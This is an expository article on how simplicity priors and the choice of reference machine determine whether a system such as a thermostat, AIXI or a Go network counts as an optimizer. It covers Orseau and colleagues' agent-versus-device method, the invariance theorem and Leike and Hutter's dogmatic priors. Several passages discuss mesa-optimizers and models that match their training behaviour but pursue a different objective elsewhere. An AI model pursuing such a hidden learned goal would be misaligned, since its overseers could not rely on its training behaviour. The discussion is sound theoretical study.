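# How the choice of simplicity prior decides which systems count as optimizers

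## Optimizers, description length and simplicity priors

In artificial intelligence and the philosophy of mind, an optimizer is a system that steers towards outcomes that score high on some goal. The thermostat is the standard borderline case between people, who are optimizers, and stones, which are not. One can describe a thermostat by a rule (heat if the room is cold) or by a goal (keep the room near 20 degrees). Both descriptions are short and predict the same behaviour. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg, 2018) places the thermostat "on the knife edge" because the two descriptions are about equally simple.

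Deciding whether a thermostat is more simply described by a goal or by a rule requires a measure of simplicity. The usual measure is program length, which depends on the programming language. The goal can be shorter in a language with a single instruction for "keep this near that", while the rule can be shorter in a language that has only if-then instructions. This matters little for thermostats. It matters much more when researchers argue in the same way that some AI system really is pursuing a goal, or that training will tend to produce systems that do, because the conclusion could come from the language rather than the system.

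### Policies, goals and planners

A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, after every history of observations. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) uses a game in which the player guesses how many heads will show when two coins land. "Always guess one" is a policy for this game, and so is "count the heads so far, and change the guess if the coins look biased".

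A utility function formalizes a goal by scoring histories or outcomes. For the thermostat, it might give 1 for every minute the room stays between 19 and 21 degrees and 0 for every other minute. Turning a utility function into behaviour requires a planner, a procedure that takes the utility function and a model of the environment and returns a policy. Orseau and colleagues' ideal planner calculates how much utility will follow each possible next action on average if the system then keeps acting as well as it can, with later utility counting for less. It picks the action with the highest total. If the heater warms the room in the model, the planner returns the policy "if cold, heat".

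If somebody rewired the heater so that it cooled, a planner with a correct model would return the opposite rule, but the thermostat would carry on as before. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton et al., 2022) defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. By that definition the thermostat alone is not an agent, but the thermostat together with its design process is, because designers who knew about the rewiring would have built it differently. We could still describe the thermostat as pursuing a goal by adding that it has a false belief about the heater, but that makes the description longer.

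The division of a policy into planner and goal is not unique either. In a 2021 episode of AXRP, an AI safety interview podcast, the host Daniel Filan described a badly written maze program to the researcher Evan Hubinger. Its variable "my_utility" holds a function that favours long paths, but its variable "my_maximizer" holds a procedure that minimises that function, so the program finds the shortest path. Going by the variable names, the program's goal is to find long paths and its planner fails to achieve it. Hubinger read the same policy as a working planner with the opposite goal.

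### Counting bits

Description length is the number of bits needed to write something down in a given language. A thermostat that registers only "cold" or "warm", can only heat or not heat, and has no memory must follow one of four possible rules, so two bits are enough to name its rule. Kenton and colleagues point out that in settings this small, a goal cannot compress the behaviour, because the direct description is already about as short as it can be. A full goal description would also need a model of the room and a planner, which take far more than two bits. "Keep the room near 20 degrees" is short in English only because the listener already knows about rooms and heaters and how to turn a goal into actions.

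To reduce the dependence on any one language, theorists measure length on a universal machine, a computer that can imitate every other computer once it has a description of it, much as a laptop can run an emulator of an old games console. The universal machine that one picks for the purpose is the reference machine. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object $x$ is the length of the shortest program that produces it there:

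$$K(x) = \min_p \{\ell(p) : U(p) = x\}$$

Here $U$ is the reference machine and $\ell(p)$ is the length of program $p$ in bits. Legg and Hutter's example is a string of a trillion zeros, which has a low $K$ because a short loop prints it. A long random string almost certainly has no program much shorter than itself. No algorithm computes $K$ in general, so in practice people approximate it. Changing the reference machine changes $K$ by at most a fixed number of bits, which is the same for every object. But that number may be as large as the differences in $K$ that decide whether something counts as an optimizer.

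A simplicity prior converts description lengths into starting probabilities, with lower probabilities for longer descriptions. The best known is the Solomonoff prior, which gives a program of $n$ bits the weight $2^{-n}$, so a 10-bit program gets about a thousandth and a 20-bit program about a millionth. The weight of an output $x$ is the sum of the weights of all the programs that produce it. *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (Filan, Hutter and Leike, 2016) describes that sum as the probability that a universal machine prints something starting with $x$ when its input comes from fair coin flips.

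Unlike the Solomonoff prior, which ignores running time, a speed prior gives less weight to slower programs. In the version that Filan and colleagues propose, an $n$-bit program that takes $t$ steps gets weight $2^{-n}/t$, so doubling the running time lowers the weight as much as adding one bit of length. A 10-bit program that needs 1,024,000 steps therefore has the same weight as a 20-bit program that needs 1,000. This penalty affects optimizers because search programs are often short but slow. A chess program can hold the rules and a search procedure in little space and then take minutes to choose a move, whereas a table with a reply to every position would be enormous but answer at once.

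Which systems count as optimizers also depends on the hypothesis class, which is the set of descriptions that an observer or learner can consider. Orseau and colleagues tested their method on a triangle that moves around a grid containing four coloured balloons. They allowed four goals, one per balloon. A device in their setup picks one of four moves in each of 24 contexts (six kinds of cell it may be facing, times four possible last moves), so there are $4^{24}$, or about 280 trillion, deterministic devices. Naming a goal from that list takes 2 bits, and naming a device takes 48 bits. A triangle that avoids the red balloon has no goal description in this class, because avoidance is not one of the four goals.

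### What a system does and what it runs

The behavioural sense of "optimizer" depends only on what a system does. It comes mainly from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, whose *True Believers* (1981) distinguishes three ways of predicting a thing's behaviour. Taking the physical stance means applying the laws of physics to its material make-up. Taking the design stance means assuming that it will work as its designer intended, which is how people know when an alarm clock will ring without opening it. Taking the intentional stance means treating it as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predicting that it will act accordingly. Dennett holds that a system is a believer in the fullest sense if the intentional stance reliably predicts much of its behaviour, and that the search for internal representations comes after the stance has worked.

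One objection to the intentional stance is that it works on everything. A lectern stands still, and one could say that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wishes to stay there. Dennett answers that this adds no predictive power, because we already knew what the lectern would do and chose its beliefs to fit. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, proposes a more specific requirement, which he calls unity. An animal seeks food in many ways and in response to many different sensory inputs, and no single chemical explanation covers just those behaviours, so the goal groups together facts that a mechanical explanation would leave separate. An ordinary thermostat does poorly by this standard, since one simple mechanism accounts for everything it does.

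Dennett calls the thermostat a degenerate case. The same control box could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so its "beliefs" are barely about temperature. As it gains a way to see occupants shivering, some knowledge of geography, and the ability to buy its own fuel from the cheapest dealer, it becomes harder to interpret as anything other than a heating system. Dennett finds no single point at which this change happens. Each addition lengthens the description of the system's rules, while the description of its goal stays about the same length.

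Dennett holds that anyone is free to adopt the intentional stance or not, but that its success or failure is "perfectly objective", and he rejects the idea that something could be a believer for one observer and not for a cleverer one. Several recent authors accept more relativity. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that whether a system meaningfully has a goal depends on an arbitrary choice of reference point. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that measures of goal-directedness show only how well a formal model fits a system. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) allows many different interpretations of one system as an agent. The two views are partly compatible, because predictive success is a fact once someone has chosen how to measure a description's complexity, and a simplicity prior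 is one way to make that choice. It remains an open question whether anything about the world favours one measure of complexity over another.

In the internal sense, whether a system is an optimizer depends on the computation it runs. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) calls a system an optimizer if it internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective that it explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but runs no search, although the person who designed it did. Training a neural network is also a search, through possible settings of the network's weights, and the paper calls the training algorithm the base optimizer. If the trained model itself runs a search of this kind, it is a mesa-optimizer ("mesa" is the paper's opposite of "meta"),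 and the objective in its search is the mesa-objective. This is distinct from the behavioural objective, which an observer would infer from the system's behaviour. Even a bottle cap has the behavioural objective of behaving like a bottle cap, though describing it this way is not useful.

The policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, illustrates the difference between the two senses. Orseau and colleagues observe that this network plays at a high level even without the tree search that normally surrounds it. A mechanical description of it is mostly a long list of arbitrary-looking weights, whereas "it wants to win" takes one line, so the network is an optimizer in the behavioural sense. They class it as entirely reactive, but one would have to examine its internals, not just its games, to tell whether its weights carry out something like a search. Even an agent's goal can be hard to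 infer from its behaviour. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) notes that behavioural experiments can identify the goal in principle, but only under assumptions, such as perfectly optimal behaviour, that are unlikely to hold for agents built on language models.

Hubinger and colleagues say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for coherent goals, so the internal sense of "optimizer" does not simply replace the behavioural one.

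### Two uses of a simplicity prior

An observer's prior belongs to someone deciding how to describe a system that already exists. It matters most when the evidence doesn't favour any one description. Suppose we can describe a thermostat by a rule or by a goal, and both descriptions predict its switching equally well. Bayes' rule multiplies each description's starting weight by the probability it gave to what happened. Those probabilities are equal here, so the odds between the descriptions stay the same however long the observer watches. If the rule is two bits longer in the chosen language, Solomonoff weights favour the goal by four to one.

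A learner's prior is the built-in preference of its training process for some functions over others. Hubinger's example on AXRP is a model trained on small mazes with a green arrow at the exit. A model that heads for the exit and one that heads for the arrow get the same training score, but they go different ways in a larger maze with the arrow in the middle. Which model training produces must therefore depend on the biases of the training process, such as its network architecture or a penalty on complicated solutions. Filan objected that gradient descent, the usual training method, selects mostly on behaviour, so behaviour should be easier to predict. Hubinger agreed about the selection but replied that the worrying cases are those where models behave identically in training and differently elsewhere. This seems right, but the argument relies heavily on knowing which functions are simple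 for a given training process, and these need not be the ones with short programs.

A short goal description under an observer's prior does not show that the training process's prior favoured a search. Hubinger and colleagues note that a tabular model, such as a learner that stores a separate answer for every position in tic-tac-toe, can never be a mesa-optimizer. Yet once training has filled the table with perfect play, an observer who knows the game can say "it plays so as never to lose" instead of listing thousands of entries. The goal description is simpler under that observer's prior, although the learner had no way to represent a search. Conversely, training might favour a network that searches, but for an objective so intricate that no observer finds a goal description shorter than a list of its actions.

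One problem is that the observer's prior and the learner's prior apply to different things. An observer compares descriptions of a system's behaviour, so two networks that always behave alike get the same verdict, but a learner's prior can favour one of them because of how it works inside. The description languages also differ. An observer of a Go program usually knows the rules of Go already, so the description doesn't need to include them, while a network has to encode whichever rules it uses in its weights. Concluding that training probably built a network a certain way because that is the simplest way to describe it therefore requires a further premise connecting the observer's measure of simplicity to the learner's.

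We can test both kinds of claim by changing the description language, the penalty for running time or the set of hypotheses, and seeing whether the conclusion changes. The system must stay fixed during the test or, for a claim about training, the task and the data must. The conclusion about the thermostat changes as soon as the language gains an instruction for "keep this near that".

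## What changes when the reference machine changes

If a language has no instruction for "keep this near that", a programmer can define one. The definition adds some bits once, and descriptions that use it are then about as short as in a language that has it built in. A programmer can add a whole language the same way, for example by writing a Python interpreter in C and then running any Python program on it. The proof of the invariance theorem uses such an interpreter to bound how much the choice of reference machine can change the length of the shortest description.

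### The invariance theorem

Take two universal machines, $U$ and $V$, and write $K_U(x)$ and $K_V(x)$ for the Kolmogorov complexity of an object $x$ on each. An interpreter for $V$ on $U$ is a string of bits that makes $U$ treat whatever follows it exactly as $V$ would. Let $K_U(V)$ be the length of the shortest such interpreter. Müller, in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, states the theorem in this form, for every $x$:

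$$K_U(x) \le K_U(V) + K_V(x)$$

To prove it, we can put the shortest $V$-program for $x$ directly after the shortest interpreter for $V$ on $U$. Given this combined string, $U$ runs the program as $V$ would and prints $x$, so the shortest program for $x$ on $U$ is no longer than the combined string. Exchanging $U$ and $V$ gives the same bound in the other direction, with $K_V(U)$ in place of $K_U(V)$. The larger of the two interpreter lengths is the translation constant. No object's complexity changes by more than this constant, however large the object is.

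Rankings are much less protected. Suppose the constant is 50 bits, and that on $U$ the shortest description of some system as pursuing a goal takes 100 bits while the shortest mechanical description takes 130. On $V$ the goal description could take 150 bits and the mechanical one 80. Solomonoff weights would then favour the goal description by $2^{30}$ to one on $U$, about a billion, and the mechanical description by $2^{70}$ to one on $V$. Since one description can grow by 50 bits while the other shrinks by 50, the order is certain to survive only if the gap exceeds 100 bits, twice the constant. The 46-bit gap between goals and devices in the balloon experiment of Orseau and colleagues could be reversed even with a constant of 50 bits.

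The constant can also be enormous. Müller takes a string $s$ of a million coin flips, which almost certainly has no short program on an ordinary machine, and defines a new machine that prints $s$ if the input is 0 and, if the input starts with 1, passes the rest to the ordinary machine. The new machine is still universal, and every old program runs on it with a 1 added to the front. But $s$ now has a one-bit program, so its weight rises from roughly $2^{-1{,}000{,}000}$ to at least a half. The same construction works for any finite object, including a description of a thermostat as an agent with beliefs and desires.

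Sterkenburg (2026) points out in *Solomonoff Induction* that the order of the choices matters. If we fix two machines and then study longer and longer sequences, the difference in complexity per symbol approaches zero, because the total difference never exceeds a fixed constant. But the two complexities of a sequence can differ by any amount if we choose the machines after fixing the sequence. Arguments about optimizers usually start from one finite system, such as a particular chess program, so the first result does not cover them.

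### How long real interpreters are

Nobody writes programs for a machine with a million coin flips built in, so the constants for languages people have designed are more useful. The best figures come from binary lambda calculus, a language John Tromp invented in 2004 to make Kolmogorov complexity concrete. Its programs consist only of functions and their applications, written directly in bits. According to Tromp's *Binary Lambda Calculus*, an interpreter for the language written in itself takes 232 bits, or 29 bytes. A version that reads and writes whole bytes takes 355 bits. An interpreter for Brainfuck, a deliberately minimal language with eight commands, takes 829 bits when written in the byte version. An interpreter for binary lambda calculus written in C takes 650 bytes, or 5,200 bits, according to IOCCC's *Most functional*, a page from a contest for obscure C programs.

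These interpreters are small by ordinary standards, but large compared with some of the objects being ranked. Tromp gives a 167-bit program that generates the infinite sequence marking which numbers are prime, and the Brainfuck interpreter is about five times as long. The known interpreters therefore guarantee nothing about how Brainfuck would rank two objects whose programs in Tromp's language are a few hundred bits long. But an interpreter's length only gives an upper bound on the change in program length. Someone may find a shorter interpreter, and for most objects the change may be far smaller than the theorem allows.

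Suppose one language lets us specify behaviour by stating only a utility function, and another has only if-then instructions. To translate from the first to the second, the interpreter fairly clearly needs a planner written in if-then instructions, plus a model of the environment if the goal language has one built in. A planner is much longer than a thermostat's rule but much shorter than a full table of chess replies, so the theorem is more useful for chess programs than for thermostats.

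### An ideal agent with a hostile prior

AIXI is Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent. It considers every computable environment, weights each one with a simplicity prior, updates the weights by Bayes' rule as observations arrive, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run it exactly, but theorists use it as a standard for intelligence with unlimited computing power.

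If AIXI only made predictions, a strange reference machine would do limited harm. When the Solomonoff prior predicts a deterministic computable sequence, the sequence's complexity limits the number of mistakes, and changing the machine changes that limit only by a constant. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that an agent that also acts has no such guarantee. Its main construction, the dogmatic prior, can make AIXI stick to almost any policy, such as "do nothing".

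The construction adds an environment that behaves exactly like AIXI's usual mixture of all environments while the agent does nothing, but gives zero reward forever once the agent does anything else. Leike and Hutter call this outcome hell. The new prior gives this environment a weight of $1/2$ and scales the usual mixture down to a weight of $\varepsilon/2$, where $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number. Every computable environment still has some weight, so the prior is still universal. While the agent does nothing, both parts of the prior predict the same observations, so Bayes' rule leaves their odds at 1 to $\varepsilon$. If the agent acts, it can expect at most $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$ of the maximum reward, which is less than $\varepsilon$. So AIXI does nothing as long as its expected reward for doing nothing, under the usual mixture, is more than $\varepsilon$ times the maximum,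 or 1% of the maximum when $\varepsilon = 0.01$.

The same construction can make AIXI do worse than chance. On a task that rewards each correctly predicted bit, a policy that gets one bit in three right gets a third of the maximum reward, while coin flips would get half. With the dogmatic prior for the worse policy, AIXI follows that policy. An agent that considers only its next reward is unaffected, because the prior discourages deviation by predicting a loss of later reward.

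Leike and Hutter also build a machine on which every policy is optimal for an agent with a fixed lifetime of $m$ steps. When the agent has two actions to choose from, the first $m$ bits of each program determine which of its actions are flipped before the rest of the program receives them. All patterns of flips are equally likely, so the agent expects the same observations whatever it does. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds a "Gödel prior", which stops a resource-limited version of AIXI from taking any actions.

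Passive observation cannot separate the two hypotheses under the dogmatic prior, just as it cannot separate the rule and the goal that both fit a thermostat. An agent can sometimes separate them by exploring, and an observer can sometimes do so by experimenting on the system. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, note that good exploration eases AIXI's problem. One method is Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks an environment at random, weighted by its current beliefs, and acts for a while as if it were the real one. Leike and Hutter are less comfortable with this remedy, because an agent that explores enough to guarantee eventual success must take actions that it expects to be very harmful or dangerous. Experiments help the observer only if the two descriptions predict different behavior in some situation that the observer can create.

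### The Legg-Hutter measure

The same weights enter a well-known measure of intelligence. Legg and Hutter wanted a definition that would apply to any machine and that would be "formally expressed, objective, and practically realisable". Their measure scores a policy $\pi$ by its average performance over all computable environments, with simpler environments counting for more. In the version that Leike and Hutter use, it is

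$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\nu} w_\nu V_\nu^\pi$$

where $V_\nu^\pi$ is the reward that the policy can expect in environment $\nu$, discounted over time and scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The weight $w_\nu$ can be $2^{-K(\nu)}$, so it depends on the reference machine.

AIXI gets the highest possible score if its own prior and the measure use the same reference machine. But Leike and Hutter prove that for any computable policy, even one that does nothing, there is a machine on which that policy scores arbitrarily close to the maximum. Changing the machine can also make AIXI do badly. Given an AIXI built on one machine, a second machine can put almost all the measure's weight on an environment where that AIXI's first action leads to zero reward forever and any other first action leads to full reward. That AIXI then scores close to 0, and any policy with a different first action scores close to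 1.

Whether a system "achieves its goals in a wide range of environments" therefore depends on how the environments are weighted as well as on the system, and one can choose the weights so that a stone scores highest. The same issue arises for Vanessa Kosoy's measure of goal-directedness, which also relies on program lengths. Pareto optimality needs no weights, so it does not depend on the reference machine. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. But Leike and Hutter prove that every policy meets this criterion, so it rules none out. Whenever a rival policy makes a different choice, some computable environment rewards the original choice and punishes the rival's.

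### Attempts to single out a machine

One proposal for banning unnatural machines requires a candidate machine and some standard machine to have short interpreters for each other. Leike and Hutter object that this only moves the arbitrary choice to the standard machine. The test would reject the machine with a million coin flips inside it but, judging by their figures, might well accept a dogmatic machine that paralyses AIXI. Running the ordinary machine on the dogmatic one takes 7 extra bits when $\varepsilon$ is 0.01. In the other direction, the interpreter is roughly as long as a description of the ordinary machine, the favoured policy and $\varepsilon$, plus a constant, and "do nothing" is a very short policy.

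Müller tried to avoid choosing a standard machine by ranking machines according to how easily others imitate them. For example, the ordinary machine needs about a million bits to imitate the one with the coin flips inside, which needs only one bit to imitate the ordinary machine. His method uses a random walk over universal machines. Each step feeds the current machine a random bit and moves to whichever machine it then imitates, skipping any bit that would lead to a machine that is not universal. If the walk settled into visiting each machine a fixed share of the time, those shares would form a stationary distribution. This would give natural machines a high weight and unnatural ones a low weight, without anyone having to decide which are natural.

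Unfortunately, the walk has no stationary distribution, because it can leave a machine and never return. Müller constructs a sequence of universal machines in which machine $i$ turns into machine $i+1$ unless the next $i$ random bits are all zero. The chance of leaving the sequence is a half at the first machine and halves at each machine after that. A walk that starts on the first machine therefore has a probability of about 0.29 of following the sequence forever.

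Some smaller sets of machines do have a stationary distribution, but somebody has to choose the set, and Müller shows that this choice is always partly arbitrary. If the same computable relabelling is applied to the outputs of every machine in a set that works, so that an output that meant one object now means another, the new set works equally well but gives the strings different probabilities. Müller concludes that every attempt to remove the dependence on the machine must fail for this reason. The argument is convincing for methods that use only the machines, but it leaves open whether something else, such as the physical world or what an observer already knows, could favour one labelling.

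Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger!*, use the environment as the reference machine. They study agents that are part of the computation that makes up their world. One example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its eight neighbours. Patterns in the grid can carry out any computation, so it is a universal machine. Lewandowski and colleagues measure an agent's complexity on the machine that is already running the agent.

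Within a given world, this removes the observer's freedom to choose the reference machine. It suits the study of agents that must keep learning, but it is hard to use for deciding what counts as an optimizer. We do not know our own universe's program well enough to measure anything in it. Even in the Game of Life, we would have to specify which cells hold the program and which hold the output. There is also little reason to expect goals to be short when written as patterns of cells, so very few things might count as optimizers under this choice of machine.

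The most developed recent proposal makes the reference machine depend on the observer instead of seeking one that is right for everyone. In *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) measure programs relative to an "information vantage point", which consists of a universal machine and a store $q$ of everything the observer can already look up. In their example, someone with no other resources needs the full text of *Hamlet*, someone with a decompression program can use a compressed file, someone with internet access needs only a short download command, and someone who knows the play by heart needs only its title.

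Their main theorem concerns log loss, which penalises a predictor for giving low probability to what actually happens. Let $M^q$ be the Solomonoff predictor with access to $q$, and let $\mu_p$ be a predictor with code $p$. On any data $x$,

$$L(M^q, x) - L(\mu_p, x) \le MI^q(p : x) + \text{constant}$$

where $L$ is the total log loss and $MI^q(p : x)$ is the information about $x$ that $p$ contains and $q$ does not. The constant depends only on the underlying machine. A rival can therefore do much better only if its code already contains information about the data that the observer lacks. Ebtekar and colleagues conclude that there is no need to worry about having the wrong machine. If a more suitable one is available to the observer, $q$ already includes an interpreter for it. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, regards language dependence as the main limitation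 of Solomonoff's theory and cites the vantage point as a possible solution.

This seems a good answer for prediction, but it helps less with classification. If a rule and a goal give the same probabilities to everything a thermostat does, they have the same log loss, and the theorem gives no reason to prefer either. Two observers with different stores can also follow the theory perfectly and still disagree about whether a Go program is an optimizer, because "it wants to win" is a short description only for the observer who has the rules of Go in $q$.

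### Whether any simplicity is objective

Nelson Goodman raised the philosophical version of this problem in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), before most of this mathematics existed. He defined a thing as "grue" if it is examined before a certain future date and is green, or is not examined before then and is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, but "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" make different predictions about emeralds first examined after that date. Which word is simpler depends on the language you start with. "Grue" seems more complex to us because its definition mentions a date, but a speaker who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" (the same definition with green and blue swapped) would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before the date, and bleen otherwise".

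Ebtekar and colleagues give an arithmetical example of the same kind. A function on the whole numbers from 0 to 18 returns 4 for 4, 8 for 8 and 11 for 11. The obvious guess is $f_1(x) = x$, which returns 0 for 0. But $f_2(x) = x + (x-4)(x-8)(x-11)$, with the answer taken as a remainder after division by 19, fits the same three points and returns 9 for 0. Each function belongs to a family of 361 similar functions, so counting alternatives does not favour either. They prefer $f_1$ because we can easily write a program that settles on it after the first data point, whereas we could not pick out $f_2$ until we had seen all three. This difference is real, but it depends on who is choosing, since someone whose $q$ contained $f_2$ under a short name could pick it out at once.

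Sterkenburg argues that Solomonoff's theory does not provide an objective simplicity either. Any probability distribution corresponds to a code that gives short codewords to likely outcomes, so every predictor favours outcomes that are simple in some language. A Solomonoff predictor is guaranteed to eventually succeed on every computable pattern because it gives each computable hypothesis some weight, and this would hold even if short hypotheses didn't get more. Any computable prediction method counts as an approximation of Solomonoff induction on some machine, so advice to approximate it rules out very little. Sterkenburg extends this criticism to claims about neural networks.

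Defenders of the Solomonoff prior can reply that the choice of language does not matter in the end, because different priors converge on the same predictions as data accumulate. They can also point to computable approximations when critics object that nobody can compute the prior. Sven Neth's *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2023), as Sterkenburg summarises it, argues that they cannot give both replies. The uncomputable priors converge in their predictions, but two computable approximations need not.

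A more practical reply is that languages people actually use mostly agree. Some evidence comes from Tromp's program for the primes, which takes 167 bits. The Haskell program Tromp compares it with takes 184 bits (23 bytes), although the two languages look nothing alike. Also, at most about a million programs are shorter than 20 bits, so no language can give short programs to more than a tiny fraction of objects. A language fixed before anyone sees the system is therefore very unlikely to contain a shortcut to that system's particular quirks. This is a good reason to dismiss the machine with the million coin flips and to be suspicious of an observer who designs a language after seeing the thermostat.

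These languages may agree about the primes partly because the people who designed them all already had numbers, lists and loops in mind. The agreement seems weakest for descriptions of goals, which matter most for identifying optimizers. English has short ways to say "keep this near that" and "choose whatever leads to the best outcome", as does any programming language with a planning library, but a language for describing circuits does not. All three are natural choices for describing systems, yet the lengths they give to a goal description can differ by about the length of a planner. When a goal description is shorter than the alternatives by less than that, agreement about the primes cannot settle whether the system is an optimizer.

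## Weighing an agent description against a device description

A planner's length matters because an observer who describes a system by its goal usually doesn't count the planner as part of the description. Orseau and colleagues make this explicit in their method. They call a description by rules a "device" and a description by a goal an "agent", and they use only a system's inputs and outputs to calculate the probability that it is an agent. Repeating the calculation with other sets of devices and goals shows how much of the result comes from the system rather than from the choice of sets.

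### Two mixtures and Bayes' rule

A device can be any policy. The observer does not know which device the system might be, and so takes a weighted average over all of them, called a mixture:

$$M_d(y \mid x) = \sum_d w_d \, d(y \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the sequence of inputs, $y$ is the sequence of actions, $w_d$ is the prior weight of device $d$, and $d(y \mid x)$ is the probability that $d$ assigns to those actions given those inputs.

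The agent side has a goal for each utility function $u$, and a planner works out the best action at every step. A single bad move would rule out a perfect agent, so each agent has an error rate $\varepsilon$. It picks one of the best actions with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and a worse one with probability $\varepsilon$. The observer treats every value of $\varepsilon$ from 0 to 1 as equally likely and averages over them. If there is always exactly one best action and the system always takes it, the average gives the first action probability 1/2, the second 2/3, the third 3/4 and so on. These multiply to $1/(T+1)$ over a path of $T$ steps. Averaging over goals with weights $w_u$ then gives the agent mixture $M_g$.

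Orseau and colleagues give the two mixtures equal prior odds. Bayes' rule then yields

$$P(\text{agent} \mid x, y) = \frac{M_g(y \mid x)}{M_d(y \mid x) + M_g(y \mid x)}$$

so the odds for "agent" are simply $M_g/M_d$. They call this probability subjective, because it depends on the observer's biases and background knowledge.

### Five paths on a grid

The experiments use the triangle and the four balloons. Described as a device, the triangle reacts only to its last move and the cell ahead, and the device mixture has to learn what the triangle does in each of these contexts. The mixture starts by giving each of the four moves a probability of 1/4. If the triangle has made the same move on all $n$ visits to a context, the mixture gives that move a probability of $(n+1)/(n+4)$ on the next visit, which is 4/7 after three visits.

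The agent description gives the triangle one of four goals, each with a weight of 1/4. Orseau and colleagues solve the maze for each balloon in advance, with a reward of 1 for reaching that balloon and 0 everywhere else, so the agent mixture starts with the best moves from every cell.

Each mixture's score on a path is its negative log likelihood, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the whole path, so lower is better. A gap of 0.69 between two mixtures' scores, or one bit, doubles the odds in favor of the mixture with the lower score.

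| Path | Device score | Agent score | Better description, with odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device, 290 million to 1 |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent, 940 to 1 |
| Takes 66 steps to the blue balloon instead of 36 | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent, 98,000 to 1 |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 | Device, 110 billion to 1 |
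| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device, 12 to 1 |

The odds here come directly from the scores. For the wall-follower, the paper also reports a posterior that implies odds of only about 31 million to one. That does not match its scores, but the triangle counts as a device under either set of odds.

Most of these results are unsurprising. A small circle involves only a few contexts, which the device mixture soon learns, and pursuing any of the balloons would not explain the path. The result for the wall-follower depends more on the list of goals. The list does not include avoiding walls, so the agent mixture has to treat much of the path as error, although Orseau and colleagues admit that one might be tempted to say the wall-follower "wants to avoid walls".

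The random path shows a limit of considering only agents and devices. Guessing every move with probability 1/4 would score 138.6, which is better than either mixture, but the method still assigns "device" a 92% probability.

Whether the system that takes the detour is classed as an agent depends on how agents are assumed to make mistakes. With a fixed error rate, a move that wastes one step counts against the agent description as much as a move in the opposite direction. *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) presents a model of human goal inference in which the worse an action is, the less likely the agent is to take it. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) names Orseau and colleagues' method as the closest to its own, but derives its model of behaviour from the principle of maximum entropy, which assumes as little as possible beyond how well the agent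 does on average. Replacing the fixed error rate with either model could change a clumsy agent's score for the same path.

### A path that changes its target

On the most informative path, the triangle heads for one balloon, turns away before reaching it, and goes to the green one. The device mixture scores 64.49. The agent mixture in which each agent has one fixed goal scores 92.14, because whichever balloon is the goal, a large part of the path leads away from it. These scores give odds of about a trillion to one that the triangle is a device.

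Orseau and colleagues then let agents change their goals. The score of the agent mixture falls to 30.30, and the triangle now counts as an agent, with odds of about 700 trillion to one. Changing only the set of agents, with the same path, maze, devices and equal prior odds, moved the odds by a factor of about $10^{27}$.

They took the idea from Baker and colleagues, whose paper opens with a woman walking down a street who pauses, turns and runs the other way. She may be acting erratically, she may have changed her mind, or she may have finished one errand and started another. Baker and colleagues tested several priors over goals, including one in which goals can change, against the goals that people attributed to figures moving in simple mazes. They concluded that people are flexible about what they count as a goal. This makes the switching agents a reasonable model of how people see such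 a path, though it does not show that the triangle has goals.

An agent that switches goals at every step could follow any path, but in Orseau and colleagues' version it explains the path less well than random guessing does. The chance of a switch at step $t$ is only $1/(t+1)$, so a switch among four goals adds a penalty of about $\ln(t+1) + \ln 4$. At step 30 this is 4.8, whereas guessing one move at random adds only 1.4. The penalty for one well-placed switch is still small compared with the 62 points that the switch saves here.

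The two agent mixtures may also differ in how they treat error rates. The switching technique did not work well with the average over all error rates, so Orseau and colleagues used 50 evenly spaced values instead. This should make little difference for paths this short.

The switching agents seem preferable because they predict the path much better than the alternatives. An observer unsure which kind of agent to use could give both kinds equal weight, with a penalty of at most 0.69, and would still conclude that the triangle is an agent. But the same reasoning applies to devices. A device that could replace one table of reactions with another halfway through might also do better than 64.49. If we always add missing hypotheses, we end up including every computable device and every computable goal.

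### A ceiling on the odds

Orseau and colleagues also consider the case where devices and goals have the Solomonoff weights $2^{-\ell(d)}$ and $2^{-\ell(u)}$. They remark that, by the invariance theorem, the device mixture then contains an "interpreter" for all agents. Describing an agent as a device therefore adds at most the interpreter's length to the description, which limits how far the odds can favor the agent description.

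Let the planner be a program of $c$ bits that reads a utility function and returns the agent's action probabilities. Putting this planner in front of the program for $u$ gives a program of $c + \ell(u)$ bits that behaves exactly like the agent with goal $u$. This program is a device, so the device mixture includes it. The same is true for every $u$, and therefore

$$M_d \;\ge\; \sum_u 2^{-(c+\ell(u))}\,\pi_u \;=\; 2^{-c} M_g \qquad\text{and so}\qquad \frac{M_g}{M_d} \;\le\; 2^{c}$$

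where $\pi_u$ is the probability that the agent with goal $u$ gives to the observed actions.

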